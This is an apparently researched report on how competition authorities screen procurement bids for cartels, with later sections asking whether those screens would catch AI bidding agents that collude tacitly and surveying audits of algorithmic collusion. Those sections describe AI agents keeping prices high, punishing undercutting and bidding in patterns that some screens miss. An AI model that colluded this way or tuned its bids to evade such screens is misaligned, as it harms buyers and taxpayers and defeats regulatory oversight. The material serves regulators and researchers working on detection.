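When the researchers trained and tested the model on a single cartel, as most earlier studies had done, accuracy rose to 93–97%. An authority looking for unknown cartels faces the harder task in the second row. The 72% accuracy there is only 14 percentage points higher than the 58% that would result from calling every contract in the sample competitive. For an unseen country, the ranking score is not far above guessing. A related method, gradient boosting, did slightly better on unseen cartels, with a ranking score of 0.71.

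The labels contain errors. Fazekas and colleagues usually could not match a court ruling to individual tenders, so they counted everything a convicted firm won during the cartel period as rigged, including contracts it may have won honestly. For each cartel, the competitive contracts also all came from later years than the collusive ones, so the model could have been detecting other changes over time rather than collusion. Adding contracts from before the cartels began gave broadly similar results, which reduces this second concern.

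The model gave higher risk scores to firms whose tenders attracted either very few or very many bids. A very low number is consistent with a cartel whose members stay out of one another's tenders, while a very high number is consistent with one that submits cover bids. A screen that flagged only low numbers of bids would miss cartels that use cover bids.

### From one market to another

Hermstrüwer and Imhof tested whether a model trained on bids from some countries could detect cartels in another, and summarised the results in the online magazine ProMarket. They collected nearly 30,000 bids from documented cartel cases in Switzerland, Finland, Sweden, Japan, Brazil and the United States, mostly for road building and civil engineering. They then trained models on the bids from all but one jurisdiction and used them to classify the bids from the one left out.

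The models classified nearly 90% of Finnish bids correctly without having seen any during training. Accuracy was above 75% for Sweden and Switzerland. The researchers say transfer between similar markets is more than 85% accurate, but their figures for individual countries show that this is not assured.

In Finland, screens that used statistics from single tenders, such as the spread of the bids, were 76% accurate. Adding each firm's average behaviour across many tenders raised accuracy to almost 90%. The averages help because a cartel member repeatedly takes part in tenders with odd patterns of bids, which a competitive firm may do only occasionally.

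The models did much worse where the rules or the product differed. Japanese buyers set upper and lower limits on acceptable bids, which pushes competitive bids close together, so a model trained elsewhere wrongly flagged many of them as collusive. In Brazil, the cartel had rigged contracts for oil infrastructure, which are so large and varied that bids are far apart even when rigged. Models trained on road building classified these widely spread bids as competitive.

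For the Ohio milk cartel, the models did worse than random guessing. The dairies mostly stayed out of one another's districts, so they submitted few cover bids that could leave a pattern. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (2025) leaves milk out of its training data because rigging did not seem to change the distribution of bids there.

The 2025 study found that rigging shifted the pattern of bids in a similar way in 12 of 13 markets, though the size of the shift varied. The normal level of each statistic also varied, even between markets in the same country. An authority therefore cannot copy a threshold, such as a coefficient of variation below 4%, from one market to another without checking what competitive bids look like there.

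### Firms that keep losing

Many buyers record who bid and who won but not what the losers bid. Two 2026 studies use only those two facts to look for cover bidders, who must bid and lose.

Villamil and Kertész (2026), in *Recurrent losers*, examined 200,065 contracts from district offices of the Philippine public works department. For each pair of firms that had met at least three times in the same office and three-year period, they asked whether one won unusually often when the other also bid. The comparison assumes that every bidder in a tender is equally likely to win. If two firms meet in three tenders with 15 bidders each, the chance that a particular one of them wins all three is 1 in 3,375.

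With 245,368 comparisons, thousands of unusual results would occur by chance, so the researchers tightened the test to keep the expected share of chance results among those flagged at about 5%. The test flagged 8,728 suspicious relationships. In 84% of these, the loser had never won a tender that both firms entered. In the most extreme case, two firms bid in the same 171 tenders, and one won 164 while the other won none.

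An efficient firm that keeps beating a weaker one would produce the same result, because unequal firms do not have equal chances of winning. Official investigations offer a rough check. Of the three offices the department had referred for suspected bid rigging, two were among the 12 with the largest share of tenders involving a suspicious relationship. But of ten offices named in referrals or criminal charges, five had a smaller share than the average for other offices where the researchers had found such relationships. Some of those charges concerned kickbacks or conflicts of interest, which need not involve cover bidding.

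*Screening for Bid Rigging with Frequent Losers in Public Procurement* (Genicolo-Martins and Azevedo, 2026) looked for firms that bid often but never won. Of about 41,000 firms on São Paulo's purchasing platform between 2009 and 2019, 2,735 had bid in at least 14 tenders without a win. Prices were 4 to 8% higher when one of these frequent losers took part than in other purchases of the same item.

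The study's ranking score of 0.94 measures how well the screen identifies firms that had bid alongside a convicted cartel member, not firms that belonged to a cartel. The score is higher than any result from the European model, but it doesn't show that the screen is better at finding cartels. Firms that bid more often also encounter more convicted firms, and among firms with similar numbers of bids, the score was only 0.54. A direct comparison is more encouraging. Of the frequent losers, 7.2% had bid alongside a convicted firm, compared with 3.4% of firms that had also never won and had bid about as often but did not meet the researchers' definition of a frequent loser.

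Genicolo-Martins and Azevedo argue that well-coordinated cover bids can defeat screens based on the spread of bids, because bids close to the winner's make a tender look competitive. Swiss screens treat a narrow spread as a warning sign, so the argument depends on whether an authority treats a narrow or a wide spread as suspicious. In São Paulo, tenders with frequent losers had a wider spread than others. When the researchers combined their screen with one based on the spread, the ranking score dropped from 0.94 to 0.61 because the two often gave opposite results. They recommend using participation records to choose where to look, then examining the bids.

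### Why most flags can be false

A screen's accuracy in a study says little about how many of its flags will be right in practice. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all contracts that are rigged. If p is the base rate, s the share of rigged contracts that the screen flags and f the share of competitive contracts that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

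In a detailed test on cartels already in its training data, the European model flagged 81% of collusive contracts and 13% of competitive ones. About 40% of the contracts in that test were collusive, and 80% of the flags were correct. If an authority applied the model to 10,000 contracts of which 5% were rigged, it would flag 405 of the 500 rigged contracts and about 1,270 of the 9,500 competitive ones, so only 24% of the flags would be correct.

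The false-alarm rate was 43% for unseen cartels. The last column of the table shows the results if the model still flagged every rigged contract, which is a generous assumption.

| Share of contracts rigged | Flags that are right, known cartels | Flags that are right, unseen cartels (at best) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 37% |
| 5% | 24% | 11% |
| 1% | 6% | 2% |

Nobody knows the true base rate of collusion. In *A Study of Bid-Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto estimate that at least about 5% of Indonesia's electronic tenders were not competitive. Fazekas and colleagues applied their model to 3.3 million contracts and concluded that about a third had gone to firms whose behaviour was potentially collusive. That estimate deserves caution because the model's high scores may partly reflect the mix of contracts in its training data. The average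 risk score was 44%, close to the 42% of training contracts that were collusive.

A flag that raises the chance that a contract is rigged from 5% to 24% can help investigators decide which contracts to examine first, but it is weak grounds for a raid. Repeated flags are stronger evidence if the errors are independent. At a false-alarm rate of 13%, a competitive firm would then be flagged in three given tenders in a row only about 0.2% of the time. But the errors often have a lasting cause. Where the buyer's rules push bids close together, as in Japan, a screen may flag the same innocent firms in every tender.

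An authority can also accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms by using tests that competitive firms almost never fail. If 5% of contracts were rigged, and a screen caught half of them while flagging only 1% of competitive contracts, 72% of its flags would be correct.

### Bids that no competitive supplier would make

Machine learning needs examples of known cartels. Another group of researchers uses economic theory to test whether a competitive supplier with any possible costs and any knowledge of its rivals would have bid as the firms being screened did. They have developed three tests, mainly with Japanese data.

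The first concerns missing close bids. Suppose a supplier with a cost of 90 bids 95 and wins 30% of its tenders, earning 1.5 per tender on average. If its rivals' lowest bid hardly ever falls between 95 and 97, the supplier could bid 97, win almost as often and earn about 2.1. A competitive firm would not keep passing up a gain of about 40%, but a cartel's designated winner might, because the cartel has told it what to bid and its partners keep their cover bids well above its own.

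*Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) found this pattern in Japanese tenders, where surprisingly few losing bids were just above the winning one. The paper calculated the smallest share of tenders that must have been uncompetitive, based on the size of the profits that firms appeared to pass up. The pattern was more common where winning bids were high. In industries investigated for bid rigging, it was also more common before the investigation than after.

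*Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2022) uses a Japanese rule that firms must bid again if every bid is above a secret reserve price. When the two lowest first-round bids are almost equal, either firm should have a roughly even chance of being lowest in the second round if the firms are competing. According to Chassang and Kawai, the lowest first-round bidder stayed lowest more than 95% of the time in data from 2003 to 2005, even when the two lowest first-round bids had been almost tied.

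When the firms in second and third place had made close first bids, they swapped places about half the time, as competitive firms would. Firms nearly tied for first place almost never swapped. A lasting cost advantage could keep one firm in front, but it would not explain this difference. The firms had probably settled who would win and had no reason to care about the order of the losers.

Few countries have such second rounds. A more widely applicable test compares narrow winners with narrow losers, as in the Ohio milk tenders. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) proves that under competition the result of a very close tender is effectively random. Suppose a supplier's bid is within 0.1 of its strongest rival's in 10% of tenders, and the supplier loses nine out of ten of these. It could win those tenders too by bidding 0.1 less,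 which would barely reduce its margin. A competitive supplier would do so, and should therefore win at least about half of its very close tenders. The same applies to its rivals, and only one firm can win each tender, so they must all win about half.

Narrow winners and narrow losers should therefore be alike in everything settled before the tender, such as who held the previous contract or how much work each firm had recently won. If the winners are incumbents much more often than the losers are, someone has probably reserved the contracts for them. If the winners have recently won much less work than the losers, the firms are probably taking turns.

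The Ohio tenders show why screens should look only at close results. Incumbents won about 83% of the tenders they entered when every bidder belonged to the cartel and 81% when none did, so their overall success rate does not reveal the cartel. The difference appears only in close results, where the estimated gap in incumbency between the cartel's narrow winners and narrow losers is 38 percentage points, leaving out two years in which the cartel had broken down. But the estimate is based on only 189 tenders, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 73 points.

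Kawai and colleagues then applied the test to about 11,000 construction tenders held by 16 towns in north-eastern Japan between 2004 and 2018. No firm had been charged with rigging any of them. Narrow winners were more often incumbents and had won less work in recent months than narrow losers. Both differences were concentrated in tenders with high winning bids, as one would expect if cartels caused them, since cartels aim to raise prices. The same method produced the estimate that at least 5% of Indonesian electronic tenders were uncompetitive.

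The authority can run these tests without knowing anyone's costs, and ordinary reasons for turn-taking, such as a full order book, do not trigger them. But a cartel can pass if its members allocate contracts by a criterion that the authority has not measured, because firms that narrowly win will then look like firms that narrowly lose. A cartel can also keep all losing bids far from the winning one, which leaves the authority no close tenders to compare, though the test for missing close bids may then catch it.

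### Cartels change their bids when they know the screen

*Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the missing close bids in Japan may be a response to screening. If authorities investigate tenders with unusually close bids, a cartel can tell its designated losers to bid further from the winner. This makes the spread look more normal but leaves a suspicious gap above the winning bid.

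The field experiment by Kawai and Nakabayashi gives more direct evidence of adaptation. They studied tenders in which Japan's infrastructure ministry scored each proposal on price and quality. When two firms' scores are almost equal, the loser's price should on average be no higher than the winner's. The researchers identified 240 construction firms that failed this test or a closely related one. In February 2019, they wrote to 106 of them, explaining the method and enclosing charts of each firm's own bids.

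Before the letters, the test statistic for these firms was 8.25, which is overwhelming evidence against competition. Afterwards it was 1.56, which could be due to chance. Among the firms that received no letter, it barely changed, from 5.80 to 5.66. Yet winning bids did not fall in the tenders the warned firms entered. These firms' losing bids were more often above the secret reserve price, where they could not win. Narrow winners still had less recent work than narrow losers, a sign of turn-taking that the letters had not described.

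A badly chosen screen can even help a cartel. Ortner and colleagues give the example of a screen that flags sudden changes in the winning bid. Suppose two suppliers with zero costs have a discount factor of 0.4, below the 0.5 they need to keep bidding the reserve price. Without a screen, each would undercut the other. But suppose the authority will inspect the bids at a known date and fine both firms heavily if the price has ever dropped sharply. Undercutting would then start a price war, which would trigger the screen and lead to fines for both firms. The suppliers are too impatient for a price war alone to deter them, but the added threat of a fine does, so they can keep their bids high.

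The researchers prove that an authority can avoid this by using tests that a competitive firm will almost certainly pass once there is enough data, even if its rivals collude. A cartel then cannot use the screen to threaten a firm that undercuts it by bidding competitively. Penalties based on such tests can also make some cartels unprofitable. The tests for missing close bids and for differences between narrow winners and losers are of this kind.

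Many authorities keep their screens secret so that cartels cannot prepare for them, while others announce them, hoping to frighten firms into stopping or confessing. According to the OECD, most screening methods come from published research, so cartels may already be adapting. To evade a screen, however, cartel members have to lower their prices or coordinate more carefully, which may mean more meetings and more evidence. Fazekas and colleagues expect their own model to become less accurate as firms adapt, and recommend retraining it regularly on new cases.

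### Which authorities use screens, and what have they found?

In a 2016 survey, 15 of 27 competition authorities said they did some screening. Interest has grown since then, partly because fewer cartel members have been applying for leniency. Applications fell by 64% worldwide between 2015 and 2020. The full extent of screening is unknown, and the OECD's 2022 review covers only what authorities have chosen to reveal.

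South Korea has one of the longest records of using statistical screens. Its Fair Trade Commission launched an automated system called BRIAS in 2006. BRIAS gives each large public tender a score, which rises if one firm wins very often, few firms bid, many bids exceed the buyer's estimate or the gap between the winning and losing bids is large. At one point, so many tenders had high scores that officials struggled to choose which to investigate. The commission had improved the system by 2018. It used BRIAS to investigate and penalise 16 cases between 2007 and 2021, 13 of them in 2018 or later.

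Brazil's competition authority, CADE, has a system called Cérebro ("brain"), which combines public and private databases. It checks for cover bids, turn-taking, stable market shares, similar wording in rival bids and clues in the files' metadata. CADE opened its first investigation based on the system in 2018 and now uses it routinely to detect bid rigging. Singapore's authority also compares texts when prices look suspicious, using software that scores how similar the bid documents are. The same spelling mistake in two firms' bids is harder to explain innocently than similar prices.

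Screening also led Switzerland's COMCO to the See-Gaster cartel. Colombia and Catalonia were still developing their tools in 2022, and Denmark was working with several other authorities on one called Bid Viewer. In 2019, the US Justice Department set up a Procurement Collusion Strike Force, whose aims include using data analysis more.

Missing or scattered data often hold screening projects back. Catalonia's authority had trouble identifying bidders and obtaining the prices of losing bids, and scattered records hampered a British screening tool. Even with good data, authorities mostly use screens to decide where to investigate, and then look for messages, documents or witnesses. Ortner and colleagues cite a case from Mexico as one of the few in which evidence from screens helped to prove collusion in court.

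## Would the screens detect AI bidders that coordinate silently?

Some screens would probably detect these bidders. Suppliers whose programs settle on the same high bid submit bids that are unusually close together, which several screens flag as suspicious. Screens for designated winners and losers would probably miss these suppliers, because they can keep bids high without designating anyone. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run procurement screens on bids made by AI agents, so any answer is an inference from how the screens work and how simulated agents have bid.

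The closest simulations use only one or two of the screens' statistics. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou used the variance of prices and the correlation between bids to choose which electricity scenarios to examine, and Agrawal and colleagues used the dispersion of sellers' asking prices as a sign of alignment. Neither study set out to measure how often such a statistic flags colluding agents and how often it flags competing ones, and neither simulated sealed tenders in which the winner is paid its own bid.

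### Bids that are too close together

Suppose three suppliers each bid 100. The coefficient of variation is zero, far below the median of 3.1% in the Ticino cartel. The relative distance (the winner's lead divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids) is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. If the suppliers bid 99, 100 and 101, the coefficient of variation is 1% and the relative distance is 1.4. A screen based on the coefficient of variation would flag this tender, but the relative distance looks competitive because there is no large gap between the winner and a cluster of cover bids.

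Relative distance can miss silent coordination however high the bids go. In Aoyagi's silent scheme, two bidders compress their competitive bids towards the reserve price and keep them in the same order. Suppose three suppliers did this under a reserve price of 1, when their competitive bids would have been 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If each bid's distance from the reserve price shrank to a fiftieth of its original size, the bids would become 0.988, 0.992 and 0.996. The coefficient of variation would fall from 33% to 0.4%, but the relative distance would stay at 1.4, because the winner's lead and the spread of the losing bids shrink by the same factor. With two suppliers, where silent coordination should be easiest, an authority cannot calculate the relative distance because there is only one losing bid.

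The coefficient of variation looks like the better screen, but the simulations are weak evidence of how well it would work. The suppliers in Tai's simulation have identical costs that never change, so they would also tie if they competed. Two bids of 1/6 have a coefficient of variation of zero, and so do two bids of 4/6. The coarse grid also distorts the statistic, which jumps to 20% if one supplier bids 3/6 and the other 4/6, a single step apart. Identical bids need explaining only when suppliers have different costs, as real suppliers do, because those differences should keep competing bids apart. The simulations that produced clearly collusive prices mostly held costs fixed, so they leave out the variation that the screen depends on.

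AI suppliers may also bid against people. If two programs bid 100 and a human supplier with higher costs bids 112, the coefficient of variation is 6.7% for the whole tender, not far below Ticino's competitive median of 8.1%, but zero for the two programs alone. For this reason, Imhof and Wallimann (2021), in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, calculated screens for groups of bidders within tenders. Using Swiss, Japanese and Italian data, they correctly classified 90% of the groups as colluding or competing. The variance and uniformity of a group's bids were the best predictors in their random forest. The cartels were all human, but of their features, close bids seem the most likely to appear among AI bidders that coordinate silently.

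A model that combines many statistics may transfer less well. If trained on cover bidding, it learns to associate collusion with a low spread together with a high relative distance, but bids of 99, 100 and 101 have only the low spread. The models that Hermstrüwer and Imhof described in ProMarket failed on the Ohio milk cartel, which left few cover bids. Researchers cannot yet retrain such models on real examples, because purely tacit collusion produces no convictions they could use to label bids as collusive.

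### Screens that look for winners and losers

The table applies six screens to three patterns of bidding. In all three, suppliers bid in whole numbers and keep the same pattern for many tenders. The buyer draws lots when bids tie.

| Screen | 100, 100, 100 | 99, 100, 101 in random order | 99, 100, 101, taking turns at 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Relative distance | No value | No flag | No flag |
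| Firms that keep losing | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| Missing close bids | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| Narrow winners against narrow losers | No flag | No flag | Flag |
| Would a lower bid have paid? | Flag, if costs are low enough | Flag, if costs are low enough | Flag, if costs are low enough |

Searching for firms that keep losing does not detect this collusion, because each supplier wins a third of the contracts and none has to bid and lose for years to make the tender look competitive.

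The test for missing close bids looks for winners that could have bid more and still won. If suppliers coordinate silently by bidding the same amount, or nearly the same, the winner could not have done this. A supplier that raised its bid from 100 to 101 while the others stayed at 100 would win nothing. Close losing bids, which are rare in the suspicious Japanese tenders, would be common among these suppliers.

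Whether comparing narrow winners with narrow losers can reveal collusion depends on how the suppliers share the work. If a lottery picks the winner, the winners are no more likely than the losers to be incumbents or to have idle crews, so the suppliers pass however much they charge. The Japanese test based on second-round bids has the same weakness. Two programs that nearly tie in the first round, with neither designated to win, could easily swap places in the second and so pass the test.

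Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers can reveal that suppliers are taking turns, whether they arranged the turns or fell into them without communicating. A supplier that has just won will narrowly lose the next tender, so narrow losers will have more recent work than narrow winners. The comparison can also reveal a silent understanding that last year's winner keeps the contract. But if the suppliers whose turn it is to lose don't bid, there are no narrow losers to compare, and the authority has only a series of single-bid tenders.

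### Would a lower bid have paid?

The last screen in the table asks whether a supplier could have earned more by bidding lower if its rivals' bids had stayed the same. The test is the same whether the suppliers agreed on their bids, learned them or copied them from the same software. In Chassang and Kawai's general condition, a competitive bidder should not systematically benefit from raising or lowering its bids, even if its costs and information keep changing.

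Tai's two suppliers fail this screen. They have zero costs and both bid 4/6, so each earns 1/3 per tender. Either could earn 1/2 by bidding 3/6 and winning the whole contract. An authority that did not know their costs would be less sure that undercutting was more profitable. If each supplier has a cost of c, sharing the contract earns (4/6 − c)/2 and undercutting earns 3/6 − c, so undercutting earns more only if c is below 2/6, which is half the bid. Once the authority has shown that costs are below that level, it can reject the hypothesis that the suppliers are competing.

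The test is much stronger when suppliers can bid in smaller steps. When two suppliers tie at 100 and either could bid 99, undercutting is more profitable for a supplier whose cost is below 98. The authority then only has to show that the suppliers' margins are larger than 2%. If three suppliers bid 99, 100 and 101 in random order, one of them could win every tender by always bidding 98, and would earn more by doing so if its cost were below 97.5. Rough figures from an engineer or an accountant might be enough to show that it was.

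One tie is weak evidence of coordination, because a supplier cannot see its rival's bid before choosing its own. After fifty ties at the same price, a supplier has good reason to expect another, especially if the buyer publishes the bids. The authority also has to allow for costs that change between tenders, which it can do by checking whether cutting all of a supplier's bids by the same percentage would have raised the supplier's total profit.

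The test's main weakness is that suppliers that optimise badly also fail it. In the two-price game of Sadoune and colleagues, the deep Q-learning suppliers chose the fair price only about 60% of the time, although it was always more profitable, so they would fail without having coordinated. One agent in the simulated Chinese drug tenders kept winning with bids far below the market average. It would fail a test of whether a higher bid would have earned more, although it was giving the buyer a bargain. An authority can avoid flagging such bargains by testing only whether a lower bid would have earned more, but it would still flag suppliers that bid too high out of incompetence or habit.

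To find out whether the threat of retaliation keeps bids high, an authority would have to learn what happens after one bidder undercuts the others. Tran and Yu forced price cuts in copies of a market and showed that two pairs of agents can charge almost the same prices even when only one pair would retaliate. Tender records sometimes contain a natural version of this experiment, such as when a newcomer bids low. If the established suppliers drop their bids sharply for a few tenders and then return to the old level, punishment becomes a more likely explanation. But the newcomer may have bid low because costs had fallen for everyone, which could also explain why the established suppliers lowered their bids.

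### Shared software and innocent suppliers

Suppliers that use the same software to estimate costs will submit closer bids even if they compete hard. If two suppliers' bids vary equally around the same average and have a correlation of r, the standard deviation within a tender is about √(1 − r) times what it would be with uncorrelated bids. The median coefficient of variation in Ticino under competition was 8.1%. The correlation of 0.053 measured between bidders on the same language model would lower it only to 7.9%, while the correlation of 0.77 found among models' forecasting errors would lower it to 3.9%, close to the cartel's median. Differences in the suppliers' real costs would offset some of this narrowing, but shared cost software could plausibly cause more false alarms than a shared bidding model.

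Collecting more data does not necessarily help. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* examined 77,684 bids by 39 bidders in auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Even pairs of bidders taken to be honest had such strongly related bids that a screen with a 5% false-alarm rate could flag only correlations above a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. That threshold was 20 to 32 times what chance alone would have required, and using a longer period did not lower it. The figures will not carry over to procurement, because these were selling auctions with much faster bidding than any public tender. Public tenders probably have the same problem, though, because suppliers in the same trade respond to the same fuel prices and specifications.

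*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) shows one way round it, using real bids from batteries that sell power in Australia's National Electricity Market. Battery owners there commonly leave their bids to software from outside providers. Bids from the same provider's software moved together, and did so more closely after a July 2025 reform gave everyone better information about how much energy the batteries held. That alone could be innocent, since the same software should respond similarly to the same information.

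Eschenbaum therefore tested whether the owners were passing up profit. The test takes power that a battery had offered at too high a price to sell, lowers the offer, and recalculates the market result. It also requires an estimate of what the stored energy would have been worth later. During evening peaks, batteries missed profitable sales that would have reduced the profits of rival owners' batteries on the same software. The bids were consistent with software that gave those rivals' profits about as much weight as the owner's. This pattern appeared only where one provider handled more than roughly 30% of the battery capacity offered at prices near the market price. Eschenbaum also formed 500 comparison groups of similar batteries that used other providers, and none explained the bids as well as the real groups did.

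The setting differs from sealed procurement because the market operator pays a common price for each region and one provider was bidding for several owners at once. The result is therefore not evidence of independent agents colluding tacitly. The method would be easier to apply to a tender in that anyone with the full list of bids can work out who would have won if a firm had bid a different price. But costs would be harder to estimate, because a paving firm's costs depend on its crews, equipment and order book, while a battery's main cost is the value of using its energy later, which a researcher can estimate from market data.

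### When there is no competitive period to compare

Investigators often compare bids during a suspected cartel with bids before or after it. In Ticino, the spread of bids changed in the month the agreement took effect. Bids from learning programs may change too gradually to give investigators such a date. The average bid in Tai's simulation rose from about 0.5, the result of random bidding, to about 0.6 over 100,000 tenders. If a program that learned faster produced the same increase in five years, prices would rise by less than 4% a year, which an official could easily mistake for inflation. If officials base their own cost estimate on past winning bids, the estimate will rise too, so comparing bids with it offers little protection.

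Language-model bidders raise the opposite problem, because there may never be a competitive period to compare against. In posted-price experiments, some models charged high prices from the first round. An authority could still compare a supplier's bids before and after it adopted the software, as researchers did with prices at German petrol stations. But it would need to know the adoption date, and it cannot tell from a list of bids whether a person or a program chose them. It could also compare prices with those in another region, if the same few programs are not bidding there.

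### Audits designed for algorithms

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, developed a more general version of the lower-bid test for online sellers. They treat a seller as non-collusive if it comes close to making the most profitable response to its market, whatever its rivals do. For each price that the seller used, the auditor finds the price that would have earned the most on those same occasions. The profit missed, averaged over all rounds, is the seller's calibrated regret:

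calibrated regret = average profit with the best replacement for each price − average actual profit

Tai's suppliers, tied at 4/6 with zero costs, would each have a regret of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 per tender. A program that learns well should bring its regret close to zero over time.

The auditor replaces each price separately because a comparison with one fixed price can miss collusion. In an example by Hartline, Long and Zhang, a seller charges 0.30 to customers it recognises as unwilling to pay much and 0.66 to everyone else, the same as its rival. Charging all customers one price would not have earned it more, but charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66 would have. Calibrated regret detects this.

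The audit also detects a case in which prices stay high without threats. Supplier A picks its bids at random with fixed odds, and supplier B learns to bid just under the reserve price. A earns about 0.37 per tender but could have earned almost 1 by undercutting B every time, so its regret is about 0.63, while B's is close to zero. The audit would fail A and pass B. It tests each supplier's own bidding, so a competitive supplier does not fail merely because its rival keeps prices high.

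Online, an auditor cannot observe what a seller would have sold at another price. The 2024 audit estimates this from the seller's random price changes, and requires the seller to use every possible price with some probability and log those probabilities. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement to use every price. For prices the seller never uses, its audit assumes the highest sales consistent with the data, so a seller that provides too little information may fail the audit.

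The refined audit comes with a guarantee of accuracy if the number of rounds is at least

2 × ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/q + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, P the highest of them, r the regret that the auditor allows, α the accepted chance of error, and q the smallest probability the supplier gives to any price it uses. With seven possible bids between 0 and 1, an allowed regret of 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 1.2 million tenders, even if the supplier never randomises and q is therefore 1. The researchers acknowledge that their bound is large and suits online markets with frequent sales. In a sealed tender with published bids, the authority would need far less data, because it would know that any bid below the lowest rival bid would have won, which leaves little to estimate.

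An auditor who doesn't know a seller's cost may pass a seller that charges more than the competitive price. Both audits assume that a seller's cost stays the same, and a seller passes if its regret is low for at least one cost the auditor considers plausible. Hartline, Wang and Zhang tested this with two Q-learning sellers whose costs were 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive outcome. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a limit of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible.

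The researchers accept that a seller that optimises badly will fail the screen without having colluded. They consider this a minor problem because good algorithms are easy to obtain and a firm has no sensible reason to use a bad one. This argument is more convincing for an online shop with thousands of sales a day than for a contractor that bids twice a month and has little data to learn from. Checks on one bidder's history alone also cannot detect dependence between bidders.

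*Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (Hespanhol and Aswani, 2020) proposes a test that allows for some mistakes by sellers. A regulator observes two sellers' prices and the shocks that affect demand, such as a change in the season, but does not know the sellers' profit functions. It assumes that competing sellers usually choose prices close to equilibrium and occasionally miss by more, with errors that follow a known type of distribution. It then finds the demand functions that make the observed prices look as competitive as possible, and rejects the hypothesis that the sellers are competing if the remaining errors do not fit that type of distribution.

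This approach needs only prices and demand data, but it relies on strong assumptions. If competing sellers make errors that differ in form from those the test assumes, it may wrongly reject competition. It would also need rebuilding for tenders, because the model leaves out costs and relies on how small price changes affect profit. In a tender, a small change usually has almost no effect until the bid crosses a rival's, when the supplier wins or loses the whole contract.

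An authority with access to a supplier's program could do more. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, trained pairs of Q-learning sellers in a posted-price market and then retrained one while its rival's strategy stayed fixed. The retrained seller learned to exploit its rival and earned more if the two had been colluding, but retraining changed nothing if the rival had been pricing competitively. In a less demanding version, Courthoud retrained a seller using only its own past records. Colluding sellers again switched to more competitive prices, but profits did not rise significantly for those that could observe their rival's prices.

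The retraining screen can detect collusion that a better program could exploit. If the rival's retaliation would make every departure unprofitable, a retrained supplier would have no reason to change its bids, and the screen would miss the best-enforced collusion. The version based on past records also needs examples of what happened after many different bids, which a program that has settled on one bid rarely produces.

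Courthoud also found that sellers that remembered only their own last price still kept prices well above the competitive level. After a forced price cut, such a seller cut its price further in the next period and earned less, then returned to the high price. It had learned to punish its own price cuts. Its rival could not see the cut and did not respond. A rule against programs that react to rivals' bids would not have caught these sellers, because they could not see their rivals' prices.

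*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) goes further and uses a program's complete set of responses. A price record shows only the responses the program actually used. Each supplier in Tai's simulation learned a response to each of 49 possible pairs of previous bids, but once both suppliers had settled on 4/6, the bid record would show only their responses to that pair. The 2026 study trained 1,800 pairs of programs in a posted-price market and looked for structural signs of collusion in their responses, without using demand data or a competitive price. Two of its measures tracked collusion more closely as the programs gave more weight to future profits. A language-model bidder has no such list of responses to inspect, because its next bid can depend on anything in its prompt and notes.

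The methods differ most in the data they require.

| Method | Data needed | Could an authority get it for tenders? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-bid test | All bids and a limit on costs | Bids often, costs with an investigation |
| Regret audits | Prices, sales, price probabilities and a cost range | Published bids can replace most of the probabilities |
| Hespanhol and Aswani's test | Prices, demand shocks and a model of demand | Partly, but the test needs adapting |
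| Eschenbaum's test | All bids, software providers and cost estimates | Providers and costs only with the suppliers' help |
| Courthoud's retraining | The program and its records | Only from the supplier or its software provider |
| Strategy graphs | The program's complete responses | Only from the supplier, and not for language models |

### A study that would settle the question

Researchers could test how well the screens work on simulated tenders in which they know how every supplier behaves. They cannot yet test this with field data. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, firms began using language models for pricing too recently for public data to exist at scale.

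The tenders should be ordinary sealed-bid ones, and each supplier's cost should change independently from one tender to the next. If costs are evenly spread up to the reserve price, the researchers can calculate the competitive bids exactly. They would need five kinds of market:

- suppliers that bid competitively, including learning programs that have failed to coordinate
- competitive suppliers that use the same cost-estimating software
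- AI suppliers that keep bids high and retaliate against undercutting
- AI suppliers that keep bids high but do not retaliate
- agents instructed to run a cartel with cover bids, to check that the screens work on what they were built for.

The researchers would let learning programs and language models bid with no instructions to coordinate and no way to communicate. They would then sort the markets with high bids into the third and fourth kinds by making an agent undercut the others in copies of each market. If no agents kept bids high when costs changed, that would be reassuring, and the researchers could still test the screens on programs written to bid high and punish undercutting.

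The people running the screens should receive only what a buyer would have, which means the bids, the bidders' names, the winners and perhaps a rough cost estimate. They should set their thresholds using data on human cartels before they see any AI bids. A second round could use screening models trained on some AI agents and tested on agents from other developers. The study should report results after 20, 60 and 250 tenders, because a screen that needs 10,000 tenders to detect coordination between two suppliers is useless to a city that holds twelve a year.

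Each market counts as one observation, however many tenders it contains, because the same agents keep repeating what they have learned. If a screen detects about 80% of colluding markets, the researchers need about 250 colluding markets to measure that rate to within five percentage points. They need about 460 competitive markets to measure a false-alarm rate of about 5% to within two points. With three language-model bidders and 300 tenders in each market, these 710 markets would require about 640,000 bids. Repeating the test with different prompts or disclosure rules would require more.

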